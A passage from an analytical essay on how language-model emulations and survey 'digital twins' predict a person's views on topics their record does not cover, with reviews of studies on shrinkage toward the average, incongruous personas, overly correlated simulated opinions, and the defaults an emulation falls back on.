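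The formula also describes the ideal end point of training, which real training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the model can't represent the ideal distribution, training tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers and lose the original model's variety. The formula also treats each question separately and assumes that the reward and the penalty cover all of them. If training never includes a question about licensing, the penalty doesn't directly protect the model's answer to it. The same weights produce the answers on interpretability and on licensing, so training on interpretability can change the answers on licensing.

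### Plain fine-tuning and unfamiliar questions

Plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Schwitzgebel and colleagues used for Dennett, has no such penalty. Two fine-tuned models that predicted Marwick's papers equally well would score the same on the training objective, even though they could give opposite answers on licensing. Builders often limit the drift by making small changes and stopping early, but this guarantees nothing about any particular answer.

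We therefore need experiments to learn what such a model does on a topic the record doesn't cover. Two papers led by Katie Kang at Berkeley suggest that networks fall back on a fairly predictable default.

The earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), was about neural networks in general. The researchers trained fairly small image and text models on eight datasets, with three measures of error. They tested the models on inputs that differed from the training data, such as blurred faces, sketches instead of photographs, and product reviews by new customers. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data.

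As the inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs tended to move toward one constant answer, which was close to the best answer possible without using the input. For a network that sorts images into categories, that answer gives each category a probability of about its share of the training data.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the signals inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and after training, these matrices respond strongly to only a few patterns. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Together, these constants produce something close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. They measured the shrinkage in image networks and proved a related result for a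 simplified type of network.

They also found exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a network, the signal grew and the output moved further from the constant answer. When they added speckled noise to photographs, a network that estimated people's ages predicted higher ages rather than reverting to its constant answer, possibly because the speckles looked like wrinkles. So an unfamiliar input doesn't produce the default if it contains something the network has learned to react to. Similarly, a question about licensing that mentions "evidence of deception" might lead an emulation of Marwick to give Marwick's arguments about interpretability, though nobody has shown this effect in an emulation.

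Only one round of training mattered for the default in these networks, but a fine-tuned language model has had at least two, and the second can determine what it falls back on. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The researchers first measured how much probability the pretrained model gave to each correct answer, and classed the questions it did badly on as unfamiliar.

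They then prepared two training sets. In both, the correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the first set, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly. In the second, half of them were B and half were C. After fine-tuning, both models favoured the correct letter on new questions of a familiar kind. As the new questions became less familiar, the first model moved toward giving each letter a quarter of the probability, and the second toward giving half to B and half to C. Only the unfamiliar training examples differed, so they must have caused the difference.

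Kang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can't easily teach a model to answer questions for which pretraining gave it no useful knowledge. The model can still reduce its error on these questions by learning what the answers tend to look like. It then gives this "blind guess" whenever a question is similarly unfamiliar. They found the same pattern with short written answers, where a model could learn to reply "I don't know", and with reward-based training, where the default answer depended on the rewards for wrong answers and abstentions.

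The experiment used one small model, trained for one task at a time, on factual questions with known answers. The researchers also say that their account fits completely unfamiliar questions best, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. For example, a pretrained model has plenty of information about the licensing debate and lacks only Marwick's position in it.

### Her habits in place of the field's view

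If the result carries over to emulations, the default need not be the field consensus. Marwick's heterodox opinions are the parts of her corpus hardest for a pretrained model to predict, so they play the role of the unfamiliar examples. Suppose the training set contains 200 such passages, and in 140 of them she rejects the prevailing view because nobody has run the right experiment. A model that couldn't learn her reasons case by case could still reduce its error by learning that she usually objects, and usually for this reason.

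When someone asks about licensing, the emulation may then object that the evidence for it is too weak. The model has only applied Marwick's most common objection to a new subject, and she may favour licensing. A user would probably still take the answer for her real opinion, because it sounds like her and departs from the consensus.

The error could even be systematic. Researchers have more reason to write a paper when they disagree with their colleagues, so a corpus probably overstates how often its author dissents. If Marwick objects in 70% of the hard-to-predict passages she published but would object to only 30% of the prevailing views on topics she never wrote about, an emulation that learned the 70% rate would object too often on those topics.

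A prompted emulation can make the same mistake if the mixture heavily favors authors who object to everything. But it is less likely to, because the model still has everything it learned about how people who write like Marwick tend to view licensing. Plain fine-tuning can overwrite some of that.

So a builder can't assume that an emulation's errors on topics the researcher's record doesn't cover are all toward the consensus. Across many researchers, the calibration slope can help distinguish too strong a pull toward the average from exaggerated or misplaced dissent.

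## How much digital twins know about the person

Nobody can run the calibration test on an emulation of Marwick until she gives her own view on licensing, but survey researchers can build digital twins of thousands of people and then pay those people to answer the same questions as their twins. The results are the best available evidence on how emulations handle questions that go beyond the record, although the record in these studies is a set of survey answers rather than a researcher's papers.

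### The Columbia experiments

The largest comparison is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, by a team based mainly at Columbia University. It covers 19 studies with 164 outcomes, all preregistered, meaning the researchers committed in advance to what they would measure and how.

The researchers built the twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions. Over half of the questions belong to personality tests, and the others cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, biases in judgement and the prices at which people would buy everyday products. The researchers put one person's complete answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into a prompt for GPT-4.1 and told the model to answer new questions as that person. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the original participants answered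 the new questions themselves.

Some of these questions asked whether people would share a particular news headline, apply for a particular job or pay higher taxes to improve healthcare. The record might contain hints, but it didn't contain the answers to most of these questions.

The team's main measures were accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. The researchers calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers across all participants for each outcome, then averaged over the outcomes. A high correlation means people who score higher than others on a question have twins that score higher than other twins.

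| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model two and a half hours of a person's answers raised accuracy by 0.014 over a blank prompt, and the difference between the full record and the demographic facts was not statistically significant. The blank prompt has a correlation above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version. The paper compares a correlation of 0.197 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

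Other set-ups did little better. The best correlation, 0.232, came from the same model at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset did not significantly outperform the original set-up. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about equally well. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions with a socially desirable answer, which suggests that an emulation of Marwick would be less reliable on licensing.

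The twins were wrong about group averages as well as individuals. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. By the paper's calculation, a survey of about ten real people would estimate the human mean equally well.

### Why accuracy hardly moved

The full record raised the correlation by about a third compared with demographics alone but barely changed accuracy. The paper explains this with an example of two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. From demographics, the model might give both a 3. From the full records, it might give them 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order and the right distance apart, but each answer is still one point off. On one real outcome of this kind, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

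Accuracy also changes very little with correlation when correlations are this low. If answers follow a bell curve and the predictions are the best possible guesses, the average gap between prediction and answer is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. The gap is 1.1% smaller than with no information about the person at r = 0.145, and 2.0% smaller at r = 0.197. The average gap in the Columbia studies was about 0.25, so going from the lower correlation to the higher one should improve accuracy by about 0.002, which is the difference the researchers measured. The twins were not ideal guessers, so the exact match is partly luck.

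The paper treats the equal accuracy as initial evidence that twins rely mostly on demographic stereotypes. The correlations support the milder conclusion that the model used the additional answers but they didn't help much. The full record nearly doubled the share of the differences between people that the twins captured, from about 2% to about 4%.

Some studies report much higher correlations because they take one person at a time and correlate the twin's answers with the person's across many questions. The Columbia team points out that an earlier study, with twins built from two-hour interviews, did this. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both within each person and across people for the same twins, and consistently found higher ones within a person.

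A model's answers to a set of questions can correlate highly with one person's answers even if the model has no information about that person. Suppose the average answer varies as much from question to question as people's answers vary on any one question. A model that gave the group average every time would then correlate at about 0.71 with a typical person's answers. An emulation of Marwick could therefore do well on a list of fifty questions about AI just by reproducing the field consensus on each. To test whether it reflects anything specific to her, a builder has to ask several researchers and their emulations the same question.

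### Whether the twins were shrunk too far

In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins differed from one another less than the people did, and the gap was statistically significant in 140 of these. The Columbia team concludes that the base model still has too much influence and that the answers are overly "shrunk" towards it.

Low spread alone doesn't establish this conclusion, because at the twins' average correlation even ideal best guesses would have only about a fifth of the human spread. The conclusion would hold only if the twins varied even less than that, and counting the outcomes where they varied less than the people can't show whether they did. In the ten outcomes where the twins varied at least as much as the people, the calibration slope (the correlation divided by the ratio of the twins' spread to the people's) can't be higher than the correlation, so the twins varied too much on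 those outcomes unless they were nearly perfect.

The team's other evidence is a set of average distances, again as shares of the scale. Twins with the full record were 0.252 from the people they represented, 0.175 from twins with a blank prompt and 0.132 from twins with demographics. The authors expected a good twin to be closer to its person than to the blank twin, but a good guess based on so little information is normally closer to the average. If answers are normally distributed and guesses correlate with them at 0.2, the best guess is on average 0.16 standard deviations from the group mean and 0.78 from the person. It is closer to the person than to the mean only when the correlation exceeds 0.71. The comparison is rough because the blank twins' answers are not quite the human average, but the distances fall in the order expected of a well-calibrated twin with little information about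 its person.

Random variation in people's own answers adds to the distance, so even a perfect copy of someone's settled views would differ somewhat from the answers they gave on a particular day. In the first test of the Twin-2K-500 twins, published by the dataset's creators in 2025, accuracy was 72%, which they calculated was 88% of the agreement between people's answers and their own answers two weeks later. People's agreement with themselves was therefore about 82% on this measure, an average gap of 0.18. The questions were different from those in the later studies, but this gap is as large as the one those studies found between full and blank twins.

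This noise can't explain the low correlation, though. If half the variation in people's answers were noise, perfect knowledge of their settled views would still give a correlation of 0.71.

Two other results suggest that the twins' answers varied in the wrong ways. Setting the temperature to zero removed random variation and slightly improved accuracy and correlation. In a study of fees and surcharges, liberals supported price regulation more than conservatives did among both people and twins, but the twins exaggerated liberals' support. A model can therefore make people's answers too close to the average on most questions and still overstate the importance of one conspicuous fact about them, such as their politics.

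Zhang and Ma also regressed the twins' errors on the people's actual answers and found negative slopes throughout, meaning that the twins tended to guess too low for people with high answers and too high for people with low ones. These slopes are not evidence of excess shrinkage by themselves, because even ideal best guesses would produce them. If such guesses had a correlation of 0.2 with the actual answers, the slope would be −0.96. Zhang and Ma then adjusted the twins' answers to match the human distribution, which widened their spread but weakened the correlations with individuals' answers for every model tested.

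Comparing the twins with another method that uses the same records is a better test of the Columbia team's conclusion. The team used XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. For each outcome, they trained it on the records and real answers of some participants and had it predict the answers of the others. Even with 650 people to learn from, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers was below 0.29. The twins had no training on the outcomes and did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. This suggests that the twins mainly lacked relevant information, rather than failing to use what they had, although a better method or a larger sample might get more out of the records.

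This result is mildly encouraging for emulations. If it carried over to them, a language model could predict Marwick's unknown views from her known ones about as well as a statistical model fitted to a survey of 180 of her colleagues, though most of its predictions would still be wrong.

### Questions close to the record

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report much better results. They built twins of 500 people from the 2023 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. For each person they had up to 949 questions and answers on topics including work, education, income, health, housing and migration. They held back 183 randomly chosen questions and gave the models varying amounts of the rest. They tested three small open models, with 60 set-ups in total.

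The most accurate set-up used Gemma 4 and reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.502. The highest correlation was 0.590, from a set-up with Qwen 3 that was 76.7% accurate. Both set-ups exceeded the best averages in the Columbia study, which were an accuracy of 75.2% and a correlation of 0.232. In one set-up with Qwen 3, the full record raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over a blank prompt, compared with 1.4 points for the Columbia twins.

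The most obvious difference is how closely the questions were related to the record. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked the held-back questions at random from a single survey, so many related questions stayed in the prompt. They had removed near-duplicates, but the models still had about 137 answers on migration and integration to help with 41 held-back questions on the same subject, and about 75 on income, taxes and benefits to help with 22. Most of the questions were about circumstances, which constrain one another. For example, a model given someone's occupation, working hours and household size can make a decent guess at their income. Only about seven of the 183 held-back questions were about attitudes, values or personality, the ones most like a researcher's opinions.

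Kinzinger and Hartmann prefer the explanation that the panel's questions reveal more about individuals than the personality and cognitive tests that make up much of Twin-2K-500. This may be part of the reason, but the new questions were probably also easier to predict. With only 38 core demographic questions, the German twins had correlations between 0.25 and 0.36, higher than the Columbia twins achieved with all their data. Closeness to the questions being predicted may matter even here, since the core included questions on employment and migration.

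The choice of model is a less likely explanation, because the German study used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, while the Columbia team tried several much larger ones without success. Scoring can't explain the gap in correlations, because both studies averaged correlations over questions in the same way. But the scoring does make the accuracy figures hard to compare, because nearly half of the German questions had unordered categories, on which a twin scored one for an exact match and zero for anything else.

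The German study also reports the spread of the twins' answers, from which the calibration slope can be estimated. Averaged over all set-ups, Qwen 3 had a correlation of 0.431 and 99% of the human spread, which gives a slope of about 0.44. The slope is about 0.48 for Gemma 4 (0.426 and 88%) and about 0.36 for Ministral 3 (0.388 and 107%). These estimates are rough because they combine averages over many questions, but all three are far below 1. The twins' answers were further from the average than the models' knowledge of the individuals justified.

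Kinzinger and Hartmann reach a different conclusion because they rate a model as better the closer its spread is to the human one. By this standard, only Gemma 4 differentiated too little between people. The standard is sensible for a company that wants a realistic population of simulated customers. But even when the models had only the demographic core, the twins had 98% of the human spread, while the correlation averaged about 0.29. Most of that variety can't have come from knowledge of the individuals. Someone who compared a few of these twins would probably still have found them convincingly different.

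Zhang and Ma come closest to testing relevance directly. They had twins fill in questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, and varied how much of the person's other data the model received. The full record gave the best results overall, but only the items most closely related to the traits did nearly as well, and sometimes better. Demographics alone did much worse. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the relevant part of the record, as expected from the arithmetic of Marwick's case, where more papers on interpretability hardly reduced the uncertainty about licensing.

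Zhang and Ma's results also show that twins can predict answers poorly even when the questions come from the same survey as the record. They repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with six models. The held-back questions, which the same people had answered as part of the same project, were mostly classic experiments on biases in judgement. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, no better than the original 72%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were within the range expected by chance. A long personality profile evidently contains little information about how someone will respond to a puzzle about probabilities.

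Given these comparisons, the most plausible reason for much of the gap between 0.197 and 0.590 is how close the questions were to material in the record, but the comparisons don't show how much of the gap this explains. Measuring that would take a study that kept the same people, models and scoring while gradually removing everything related to each question. A builder could do the same with a researcher's corpus by deleting first the passage that answers a question, then every paper on that subject, and then those on neighbouring subjects. Deleting only the passage would be like the German test, and would probably make the emulation look far better than it is on topics the corpus doesn't cover.

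### Questions from outside the survey

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, asked twins both kinds of question. They used Qwen 3 14B, another small open model, to build twins of participants in France, Germany and Spain from a European survey of people over 50. Each twin in one set had about 175 of the person's answers, on subjects such as health, work and money, while each twin in the other set had seven demographic facts.

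They first removed a single question from the record and asked the twin to answer it. They left related questions in place, which they acknowledge may have helped the twins. For whether people expected to be working full-time after 63, the correlation rose from 0.08 with demographics to 0.28 with the longer record. For people's chances of living to a given age, it rose only from 0.44 to 0.50. Demographics already did well on that question, probably because the twins could work from the person's age. A conventional statistical model, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 0.44 on the work question and 0.54 on the survival question.

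Garzón and colleagues conclude that their twins, especially those given only demographics, drifted toward the middle. One of their checks sorted people into low, middle and high groups, once by their real answers and once by the twins' predictions. The people the twins put in the low group had higher real answers, on average, than the people who belonged there, and the reverse was true of the high group. This check has the same flaw as Zhang and Ma's error slopes, because any imperfect prediction will put some people in the wrong group. The overall distribution of answers is better evidence, and twins with longer records matched it more closely on 12 of 15 questions.

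The researchers then asked the twins questions from outside the survey. Some came from a 2023 European Union poll on financial literacy, including one about how long people could cover their living expenses if they lost their main income. Neither set of twins reproduced the national pattern of answers to this question. Some of the mismatch may reflect a real difference in age, since the poll included adults of all ages and the twins all represented people over 50. The poll also contained no answers from the people the twins represented, so the researchers could use it to test whether the twins were realistic as a group, but not whether any twin resembled the person it represented.

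Garzón and colleagues also built twins of Americans from a different survey, with an average of 465 answers each. They gave these twins questionnaires from an older study of 270 American workers, which had examined how saving for retirement depends on financial knowledge, tolerance of risk and concern for the future. The longer records made the twins more varied. On the questions about the future, 90% of the response patterns were unique, compared with 57% for twins with seven demographic facts. But there were again no individual answers to compare with the twins' answers, so the test could not show whether greater variety on a topic the records don't cover corresponds to real differences between the people.

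The twins' answers also predicted one another too well. The three attitudes and their interactions explained 59% of the variation in how much people saved in the original study, but 85% among the twins with longer records. These twins reproduced the study's most complex finding, an interaction among all three attitudes, at about half the strength. They also reversed the direction of one simpler interaction and showed another that the study had not found. Similarly, in Zhang and Ma's personality questionnaires, individual items were often more strongly related to the underlying trait in twins than in people.

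Part of this tidiness may only mean that people answer questionnaires more carelessly than language models do. But models may also treat people's opinions as more consistent than they are, which would matter for silent topics, where an emulation has to infer one opinion from others. Suppose the true correlation between opinions on Marwick's topic and opinions on licensing is 0.3, but the model behaves as if it were 0.6. It will then place her twice as far from the consensus on licensing as her papers justify. Her emulation would have a definite, distinctive opinion that is plausibly connected to her published work, but half of its distance from the consensus would come from the overestimated correlation.

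## People with unusual views and unusual combinations of views

A model that links opinions too tightly does worst on people who hold one opinion without the others that usually go with it. Average accuracy can hide this, because on any one question most people give a common answer.

Suppose a builder makes emulations of 100 researchers, of whom 80 favour licences for large training runs and 20 oppose them. If every emulation answers "favour", the set scores 80% overall, but 100% on the majority and 0% on the dissenters. Suppose another method gets three-quarters of each group right. It looks worse because it scores only 75% overall, although only this method uses any information about the individuals. Averaging the two groups' scores reverses the ranking, because the first method then scores 50% and the second 75%.

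Likewise, an emulation of Marwick that scores well by repeating the field consensus still gets every one of her heterodox views wrong.

Simulations can do worse than giving everyone the same answer. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's decisions about privacy in five earlier studies. The best set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro with personal information about each user, scored 40.4%. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question scored 48.8%, though this baseline had the advantage of being calculated from real answers, including those of the people it was predicting.

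Making people seem more alike can also raise a model's average accuracy. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that adding a demographic profile raised average accuracy for five of seven models, by up to 0.27, but only by making individuals seem more like their group. The paper recommends judging personalisation by how well a model preserves individual differences, not by average accuracy.

### Personality scores at the extremes

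*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested separately how well models did on typical and unusual people. It used the Facebook posts of 125 people whose scores on the Big Five personality traits were known. GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) read each person's posts, typically about 870 words, and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person.

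The researchers measured the average distance between predicted and actual trait scores on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared it with two baselines. In one, the same models filled in the questionnaire without seeing any posts. In the other, a program drew scores at random from the distribution in an earlier survey of over 130,000 people.

The posts often made little difference. On Openness, which covers curiosity and interest in ideas, Gemma's error was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them, while GPT-4's fell from 0.58 to 0.50 with them. Llama's error on Agreeableness fell much further, from 1.33 to 0.68. But random draws had an error of 0.75 on that trait, so the posts may mainly have corrected Llama's very bad default.

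Random draws are also a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, predicting the average score for everyone produces errors 29% smaller than drawing at random from the same curve. GPT-4's error on Openness was 0.50, which is 26% below the 0.68 for random draws. The comparison is rough because the 125 people differed from the survey population, but a gain of this size is possible without knowing anything about the individuals.

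Di Cursi and colleagues divided people into the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter on each trait. GPT-4's errors on Openness were about 1.1 in the lowest quarter, 0.4 in the middle and 0.2 in the highest. For people with low Openness, it did worse than random draws. The median score in the sample was 4.25 out of 5, and these errors are roughly what you would expect if GPT-4 gave nearly everyone a high score.

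On other traits, too, the models generally did better for people in the middle of the range than for those at the ends, or did well at one end and badly at the other. GPT-4 was a partial exception, because when it answered the whole Agreeableness questionnaire at once, the posts helped in more than one part of the range, especially the lowest quarter. The Columbia team's *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins also tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views.

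Even the best possible guesses have larger errors at the extremes, so such errors don't prove that a model has shrunk its answers too far toward the average. If people's answers follow a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone produces errors about four times as large in each outer quarter as in the middle half.

The results of another experiment are harder to explain by missing information. The researchers gave the models each person's five actual trait scores, with no posts, and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match. A competent model should have had small errors for everyone. GPT-4 clearly beat the baselines across the whole range on Extraversion and Neuroticism, but was less consistent on the other traits. The small models often did no better than the baselines at one end of the range or the other, where they gave answers that were too ordinary even though they had been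 given the people's scores.

Giving the models more text didn't reliably reduce their errors. When Di Cursi and colleagues fed GPT-4 the six longest sets of posts piece by piece, some errors fell, some stayed flat and some rose. The small models' errors varied more, and Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words. Six people are too few to establish a trend, and even a large number of Facebook posts may contain little evidence about some traits. The models are also old, and the researchers acknowledge that newer ones may do better.

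### When a stated view doesn't fit the person

Someone can be unusual by combining opinions that rarely go together, even if none of them is extreme. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a description of such a person an incongruous persona. Their example is a political liberal who supports higher military spending. In the survey data they used, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

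Liu and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2, a short description of a person. It named a group and a stance on one issue, and the models had to write statements that the person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged which side each statement supported, and its judgements closely matched those of human raters. These are the average percentages of statements that supported the stance in the prompt:

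| Subject | Stance with no group | Stance common in the group | Stance rare in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, the models scored 9.7 percentage points lower when the stance was rare in the group than when it was common. The gap was largest in politics, where even GPT-3.5, the most steerable model, dropped from 100% to 83.5%.

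The prompt stated the person's political stance, so the models didn't have to infer it. Naming a group that usually agrees with that stance made almost no difference, but naming the opposing group lowered scores by nearly 16 points. In the mixture picture, a statement of someone's view should rule out nearly every author who disagrees with it. In these models, the group label partly overrode the statement.

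An emulation could therefore get a question wrong even when the corpus answers it. Suppose Marwick has argued in a blog post that developers should publish their models' weights, and few people who share her other views agree with her. An emulation with the same weakness would sometimes argue against publication, even with her post in the prompt.

The models in this experiment date from 2023, and newer ones follow instructions much better. They still have trouble inferring an unusual preference from hints. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested OpenAI models on preferences that users had revealed only indirectly in past conversations. The GPT-5 models got 40 to 55% right. Across all the models tested, accuracy was lower for preferences that went against the stereotype of the user. The paper attributes this to the models relying on what is typical of the population.

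### Training a model to keep the exceptions

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this weakness through training. Their method gives the model a person's background both as ordinary text and as a list of numbers that summarises the text's meaning. A small network converts this list into 32 artificial tokens that the language model can process like words.

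Training then goes through a series of survey questions the person has answered. For each question, one step moves the model's internal representation of the person toward their real answer and away from the other options. A second step trains the model to put that answer into words. Finally, a light round of fine-tuning adapts the model to the test.

The researchers tried this on three small open models with respondents to the American Trends Panel, a large US survey. They classed about 61% of their cases as incongruous, meaning that the person's stance differed from the most common one in their group. With multiple-choice questions and several traits per person, it is evidently normal to be unusual in some way. They also scored incongruous people separately, which makes the results more informative than an overall average:

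| Model and people | Plain prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, typical | 29.3% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, incongruous | 27.8% | 36.5% |
| Mistral, typical | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Mistral, incongruous | 26.8% | 38.2% |

(The paper's figures for the third model, Llama 3.1, differ from one table to another.)

Accuracy on incongruous people rose by 9 to 11 points, but accuracy on typical people rose slightly more, so the gap between them widened. This looks like a general improvement in answering the survey rather than a fix for the specific difficulty with incongruous people. The gap was already surprisingly small before the improvement, possibly because the paper seems to classify whole people as incongruous, and such people may still give ordinary answers to many of the test questions.

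Some of the gain may have come from learning which answers are common. On politics, Qwen and Mistral both started at 13.8%, which suggests they were giving nearly everyone the same wrong option. After training, Mistral reached 47.2%. It could have made much of that gain by switching to a more popular option, and the paper doesn't include a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

On PersonaChat, a collection of short character descriptions that mostly fit expectations, ordinary fine-tuning scored 99.9% and Chu and colleagues' method scored 97.6%. A builder who tested only on characters like these would have no reason to suspect a problem with unusual ones.

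In 12.5% of the roughly 400 errors analysed in the paper, the person held views that seemed to conflict, such as support for military spending alongside social liberalism, and the model replaced them with one consistent position. The researchers think their own training of the model may contribute to this by penalising contradiction. They also blame training data dominated by people whose opinions are consistent with one another. In another 26.5% of the errors, compressing the person's background into a short list of numbers tended to preserve their broad political leaning but lose the particular views that departed from it.

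### Opinions that fit together too well

Studies not designed to test unusual people also find that simulated opinions are too strongly correlated with each other. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' simulations of them. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model.

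If a simulation overstates the correlation between two opinions, it can produce too few people with unusual combinations of views. Suppose half of a population holds opinion A and half holds opinion B, with some people holding both. If the correlation between the opinions is 0.3 (each explains about 9% of the variation in the other), 35% of people hold just one of them. If the correlation is 0.8 (64% of the variation), only 10% hold just one. A simulation with the higher correlation could match the popularity of both opinions exactly and still lose more than two-thirds of the people with mixed views.

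*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports the same distortion for misinformation. In simulated answers, believing a false claim and sharing it go together much more closely than they do among real people. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models also consistently overestimate how common the main opinion in a subgroup is, which makes minority views rarer in simulated answers than in the real subgroup.

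The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that ordinary people's political beliefs are only loosely connected, and that tighter connections are found mostly among the politically engaged. Researchers spend years thinking about how the questions in their field relate to one another, so a model that predicts consistent views might describe them better than it describes the public.

The most relevant result suggests otherwise. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Shi and Haupt (2026) simulated philosophers and found that the simulated answers correlated too strongly across questions. Training the model further to prefer some answers over others fixed only part of the problem. Philosophers resemble Marwick much more than survey respondents do, so a model that makes philosophers too predictable would probably do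 the same to researchers in her field.

### Reasons as well as opinions

Survey simulations usually supply opinions without the reasons for them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the prompt included a liberal's support for military spending but not the reasons for it, so the combination looked like an anomaly. Marwick's corpus, by contrast, contains forty papers of argument, which may explain why her views belong together.

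In her blog post on publishing weights, she might say that outside researchers can't alter a network's internals without them. She has always held that claims about internals count for little until someone has tested them by making such alterations. That standard makes her position on weights unsurprising, even if most of the people who share her other views reject it. A model could also infer from the same argument, without relying on what people like her usually think, that she would want developers to release intermediate versions from training.

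None of these experiments shows whether models do this for a real researcher. Di Cursi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more text, but a Facebook post rarely explains why its author would agree with an item on a personality questionnaire. GPT-4 did better with explicit trait scores, which suggests that a strong model can sometimes use clear information about an unusual person, though a trait score is much easier to apply than an argument.

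A builder could test whether Marwick's arguments help an emulation reproduce her heterodox views. For each such view she has published, the builder would remove every statement of it from the corpus and ask the emulation about it twice, once with her supporting arguments still in the corpus and once without them. An emulation that always gave the field consensus would score zero on this set. If removing the arguments made no difference to the score, the emulation would probably be relying on what researchers like Marwick tend to think and not on her reasoning.

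Even a model that used her reasons well might not predict her view on licensing, because her strictness about evidence could support either side. The model would have to weigh the arguments as she would. Models have done badly at a simpler version of this task. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), they received conflicting claims based on a person's sex and education, and failed to reason from them to the person's answer.

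## Which default the emulation falls back on

When a model can't work out Marwick's view on licensing from her arguments, it may fall back on the consensus in her field. It could also fall back on other defaults, some of which would attribute to her a view that most of her colleagues reject.

### One question, six answers

Suppose a user asks Marwick's emulation whether governments should require a licence for training runs above a certain amount of computing power. As before, 80% of her field favours licences. Her blog post on publishing weights links her to a smaller school of researchers, who campaign for open models and mostly oppose licences. The best-known researcher with a similar outlook is Viktor Halloran, also invented, who gives dozens of interviews a year and wants a worldwide limit on chip production. Each default would give the user a different answer in Marwick's style:

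| Default | Source of the answer | What "Marwick" would say |
|---|---|---|
| Public's average view | What adults in general think | "Yes. Companies building something this dangerous should need permission." |
| Field consensus | What most alignment researchers think | "Yes, above a high threshold. Computing power is a crude measure, but we can check it." |
| Stereotype of her school or employer | What people expect of someone with her affiliations | "No. Licences would shut out the independent researchers who find the flaws." |
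| The chat assistant's opinions | Positions the model takes by default after post-training | "Licensing has benefits and costs. A tiered scheme could balance safety and innovation." |
| Nearest famous figure | The published views of Halloran | "Licences are too weak. We need a limit on how many chips anyone can make." |
| Refusal or hedging | A habit of avoiding positions | "I haven't studied this enough to have a view." |

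Several of these answers favour licences to some degree, so a bare yes wouldn't show which default produced it, and the reasons given are more informative. The hedge is a false statement about Marwick, whose friends have heard her opinions on licensing, even though it looks like the most cautious answer.

### The public's average view

A language model trained on internet text might fall back on what the public thinks. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested this on nine models of the time. They asked each model 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, with only the question in the prompt, and recorded the probability it gave each answer.

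The paper compares a model with a group of people by calculating how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of answers into the other, as a share of the greatest possible distance. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in the group chooses the first and the model always chooses the second, the distance is one step out of three, or 0.33. The reported score is one minus this distance, averaged over questions, so a perfect match scores 1.

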